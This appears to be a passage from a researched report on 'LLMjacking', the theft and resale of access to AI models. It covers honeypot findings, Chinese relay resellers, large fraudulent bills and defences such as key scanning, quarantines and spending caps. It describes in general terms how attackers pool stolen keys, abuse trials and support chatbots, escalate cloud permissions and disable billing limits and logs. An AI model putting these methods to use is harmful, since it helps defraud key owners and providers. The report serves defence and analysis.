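Pillar Security, a firm that sells protection for AI systems, built a honeypot that imitated these servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) linked some of them to a marketplace that advertised models from more than thirty providers through a single service. Scanning programs first searched the internet for open servers. On average, two to eight hours later, computers connected with the marketplace tested which models those servers offered and how well the models answered. The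 marketplace advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. In a shorter summary of the research, Cohen and Fogel put its discounts at 40 to 60 per cent.

Stealing access to an open server differs from using a stolen key, because the server has no key to steal. It often runs a freely available model on machines the company owns or rents, so the company loses computing time and may never receive a bill for tokens. Requiring a login would shut out these users immediately, whereas replacing keys would not help.

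Bizarre Bazaar accounted for only some of the 35,000 sessions. By late January, 60 per cent of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to files, databases and other tools. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed connection between the two campaigns.

It is also unclear how much of the marketplace's stock came from open servers. A server running a free model cannot supply Claude or GPT, so the marketplace must have had other sources if it really sold everything it advertised. These could have included exposed customer-service chatbots and other machines that pass questions on to a paid commercial model. Pillar saw the marketplace's computers testing its honeypot. It is reasonable to infer that the marketplace then sold access to servers of this kind, but the testing does not prove it.

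Cohen and Fogel call this the first publicly attributed campaign of its kind. They attribute it only to an alias, "Hecker", which they took mainly from a greeting on the marketplace's administration page and from technical records the marketplace shared with another service.

### The relay market

A much larger resale business serves customers in China, where Anthropic and some other American companies do not offer their models. Its sellers run "relays", also called transfer stations, which forward requests to the American services. Matt Lenhard investigated the relays in July 2026. The programmer Willison (2026) summarised the findings on his blog, and *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, by skybrian, reproduced passages from Lenhard's article.

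Lenhard found that relay operators pool accounts from several sources. They sign up for free trials in bulk, pay with stolen cards, or pay with their own cards and dispute the charge after using the tokens. They also send customers' requests through company support chatbots that have no strict limits. Emily Sands, head of data and AI at the payments company Stripe, described similar fraud to Fortune (2026), in which people open many accounts at one AI company after another. An AI company's free trial is worth more to a reseller than a trial of ordinary software because it comes with tokens that other people will buy.

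Other methods are closer to breach of contract than theft. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes operators who divide one flat-rate subscription among several customers or resell quota its owner has not used. Qian could not establish what share of the accounts depended on stolen or fraudulent cards. Unit 42, the threat-research and incident-response group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reports that relay operators also use stolen keys. In cases it investigated, operators added a stolen credential to a relay within minutes.

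The prices can be astonishingly low. One package in Lenhard's article offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. Lenhard described this as roughly $0.13 of usage for each dollar spent, which would make it a terrible bargain. The figure looks like a mix-up of currencies:

425 yuan ÷ 3,333 = 0.13 yuan for each dollar of credit

At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is less than two US cents. Qian reports that the more usual price is one yuan, or about 14 cents, for each dollar of tokens.

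However, a buyer may not get the advertised model, because the relay can quietly send the request to a cheaper one and relabel the answer. Qian cites an audit of 17 such services by researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre. On a medical test, what the proxies sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent, while the official service scored almost 84 per cent. Operators can also keep the customers' prompts and the models' replies, which would be valuable for training other models. Several Chinese developers whom Qian cites say the cheap access is mainly meant to attract customers, and the real profit comes from these logs. Qian found no proof that operators sell them systematically.

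Lenhard was surprised by how mature the market was. It has price-comparison sites and affiliate programmes, and one directory runs a daily lottery for API keys and publishes a method for entrants to check that the draw is fair. The ten busiest relays together receive 3.6 million visits a month. This figure counts visits rather than customers, and Lenhard's main source was one Chinese forum thread. But Okta's *Free tokens for sale* also found that Chinese-language offers appear to outnumber those of English-speaking criminals and to operate on a larger scale.

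### Relays and the /aicg/ proxies

A relay works much like the proxies that role-players shared. In both cases the software is free and has honest uses. Most relays run on one-api or its more actively developed offshoot, new-api. Willison describes both as legitimate products for spreading requests across several keys.

The customers are different. Many are programmers who want cheap help with code, and some companies route their internal work through relays. The business is also more specialised. Qian describes separate merchants who sell accounts, foreign phone numbers and payment cards to relay operators, who then sell access to smaller resellers. Few participants run more than one or two of these stages, so if a provider bans a relay's accounts, the operator can buy new ones from the same merchants.

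None of this shows that the relays descended from the 4chan proxies, because anyone sharing many accounts among many users needs to pool the accounts, meter usage and forward requests. The blogger gogoduck912 traces one-api and the early resale of OpenAI accounts to China's loss of access to ChatGPT, which would give the relays a separate origin. One blogger's history is weak evidence, but it fits the relays' customers better than a 4chan origin does. However, in 2024 Permiso had already found both kinds of software, OAI Reverse Proxy and One API, running on keys stolen from its clients.

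### Half a million calls

*The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published by Google Threat Intelligence Group on 2 November, contains the highest charges that investigators have reported so far. It draws on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled during the year. The victims included financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes Google's finding that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. These actual daily charges were more than twice the $46,080 that Brucato gave in 2024 as a theoretical maximum.

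Google also found a division of labour. Some groups break in, and others, which it calls "LLM Mixers", pool the stolen access and sell it to subscribers. One such service, Jet Night, advertised unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, twice the price of the proxy that Sysdig had found in 2025. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in 8 hours"), reports that the attacker in this case sent more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours and that Jet Night passed nearly $1 million in costs to the victim. If the two figures belong together, the cost was about

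$1,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = $2 a call.

*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) gives the same numbers but attributes the bill to "one incident" and the calls to "one case". The calls may therefore come from a different break-in, or from only the busiest part of a longer one. The $2 figure is a rough estimate that depends on Antipov's reading.

Two dollars is a high price per call. Requests made with Permiso's bait key cost less than five cents each in 2024, and those through the $30-a-month proxy cost about 16 cents by the proxy's own count. But $2 is plausible for an AI agent that resends a large body of code at each step. At the illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, it pays for 200,000 tokens, far more than a normal chat message uses. A more expensive model could reach $2 with fewer tokens.

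Jet Night could not have paid one victim's bill legitimately, because that would have taken more than 16,000 subscribers, each paying for a full month. At $1 million in eight hours, the charges averaged $12,500 every six minutes, much less than the "six digits in six minutes" in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

A bill of nearly $1 million also appears in Unit 42's account and in Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026). Okta's wording closely follows Unit 42's, so the two probably describe the same case, and Google could be describing it as well. The three accounts alone don't show that there were three victims.

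Mandiant's other cases include a group it calls UNC6993, which got in through a misconfigured key, tried to create more keys and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. Another intruder watched the victim's billing page to see how much damage the requests had done. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Sugue that stolen tokens could also bring "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks", because hackers do not have to pay for AI agents they run on someone else's account.

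### Who pays

The first loss falls on different people depending on where the reseller got the access:

| Source of access | Who bears the cost first |
|---|---|
| Stolen API key or cloud account | The customer who owns it |
| Free trials opened in bulk | The AI company |
| Stolen payment card | The cardholder, or the AI company if the bank reverses the charge |
| Unguarded support chatbot | The business that runs the chatbot |
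| Open server with a free model | Whoever owns or rents the machine |

Unit 42 says that customers whose keys are stolen have "very little recourse" to recover the money, and that the cost could bankrupt a small business. Unit 42 is well placed to know because it responds to such incidents, but it also sells products meant to prevent them, and it doesn't report how many refunds victims requested or received. AWS billed Permiso $3,500 for the use of its bait key, but Permiso was not a typical victim because it had leaked the key on purpose.

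AWS says it shares responsibility for security with its customers. In practice, customers are expected to protect their own keys, which gives a provider some grounds for treating any use of a valid key as the customer's. The customer can reply that the provider is better placed to notice when an account that normally spends $50 a day starts spending thousands an hour.

AI companies also have a more immediate financial reason to stop free-trial abuse than to stop key theft. When someone abuses a free trial, the company pays for the computing and receives nothing, whereas it can still bill the owner of a stolen key. A provider that wants to keep its customers has good reasons to stop both.

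### Finding leaked keys

Theft is easiest to stop before anyone uses the key. GitHub scans public code for keys and notifies the companies that issued them, so they can cancel the keys or take other action. This service is free for public projects but covers only GitHub, so security researcher Silas Cutler started KeyDrop, which looks for exposed keys across the wider web. According to Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys*, it had logged 4,700 sightings of just 103 different OpenAI keys by September 2025.

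One project found the 103 keys where anyone could see them, so they are a small sample of continuing leaks and not an estimate of the total. The project could not find keys stolen from private storage or infected computers. Unit 42 warns that attackers have recently stolen large numbers of credentials by planting malicious code in packages that programmers download.

Finding a key helps only if the issuer acts on the report. Google and OpenAI work with KeyDrop on automated reporting, and OpenAI also has a form that accepts anonymous reports. AWS takes reports by email, and Microsoft takes them through a web portal. Both methods are slow for a researcher with hundreds of keys to report.

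Cancelling a stolen key immediately is the safest response, but it can break the customer's own product. AWS told Consumer Reports that it notifies affected customers and may quarantine a key to reduce the risk without disrupting their systems. Since October 2024 its quarantine has covered Bedrock, which closes the gap that Permiso found. AWS still has to act quickly, because strangers tried Permiso's key within minutes.

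### Limiting what a stolen key can do

Unit 42 and Sysdig both recommend credentials that expire soon, which are less useful to a thief than keys that work for years. But at the rate Antipov describes in the Jet Night case, a credential that lasts one hour would still allow about $125,000 of use. Attackers also steal login sessions, which may let them obtain fresh credentials.

Narrow permissions limit a key to the models and actions that a program needs, but an intruder who can change those permissions can get round them. Business Standard (2026) reports that in a May 2026 case investigated by the security firm CrowdStrike, an intruder had a long-term key that could not at first run the AI models. The intruder obtained temporary credentials, raised the account's permissions, completed the steps needed for model access and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. A company therefore needs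 to restrict who can change permissions as well as who can run a model.

Unit 42 also advises companies to accept requests only from their own networks where the service allows it. A stolen key would then fail on a reseller's proxy server. This restriction works less well if the intruder is already inside the victim's cloud account. TechRadar reports that one of the attackers in Google's study used the access they had gained to set up publicly accessible proxies.

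Spending controls are the most obvious protection against a huge bill, but many only alert the customer when spending passes a set amount, and the charges continue until somebody reads the message and acts. Willison wants AI companies to offer a hard cap on each key, which would stop an application from working as soon as its spending reached the limit. At $125,000 an hour, a $1,000 cap would end the theft in about half a minute, provided the company counted the charges that quickly.

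But a thief who reaches the cap also shuts down the customer's application. Lenhard describes attackers who send floods of requests only to waste a company's money, and a cap would turn that attack into an outage. For a hobbyist or small business, a few hours offline is usually much better than a ruinous bill, though a hospital or bank might reasonably choose to go without a cap. According to Unit 42, many providers set no token limit by default, to avoid interrupting work whose cost is hard to predict. Unit 42 has also found that intruders with powerful accounts can remove billing limits and switch off alerts.

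Attackers can use the same accounts to switch off logging. Where prompt logs survive, they help the owner reconstruct a break-in but do not stop it. They also create another store of private text that the owner must protect.

Unusual use of a language model is hard to detect because every use is simply a call to the model, whereas a program that mines cryptocurrency puts a recognisable load on a computer. Sysdig's researchers, quoted by MSSP Alert, say that one legitimate user may make 500 to 1,000 calls a day or more. Unusual use is easiest to detect at a company that does not use AI services at all. In several of Mandiant's incidents the attackers had to activate the models first, and Google recommends treating any unauthorised activation as a critical security incident. A company that already runs thousands of AI agents has no such clear signal, especially if the thief starts slowly.

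In April 2026 Anthropic also began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie, to make false accounts harder to open. Qian expects relay suppliers to get round the checks with forged documents or by paying people in poorer countries to complete them, as sellers of verified accounts did for the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin. The checks may still raise the price of a false account. They do little against stolen keys, because the thief uses an account that a real customer opened.
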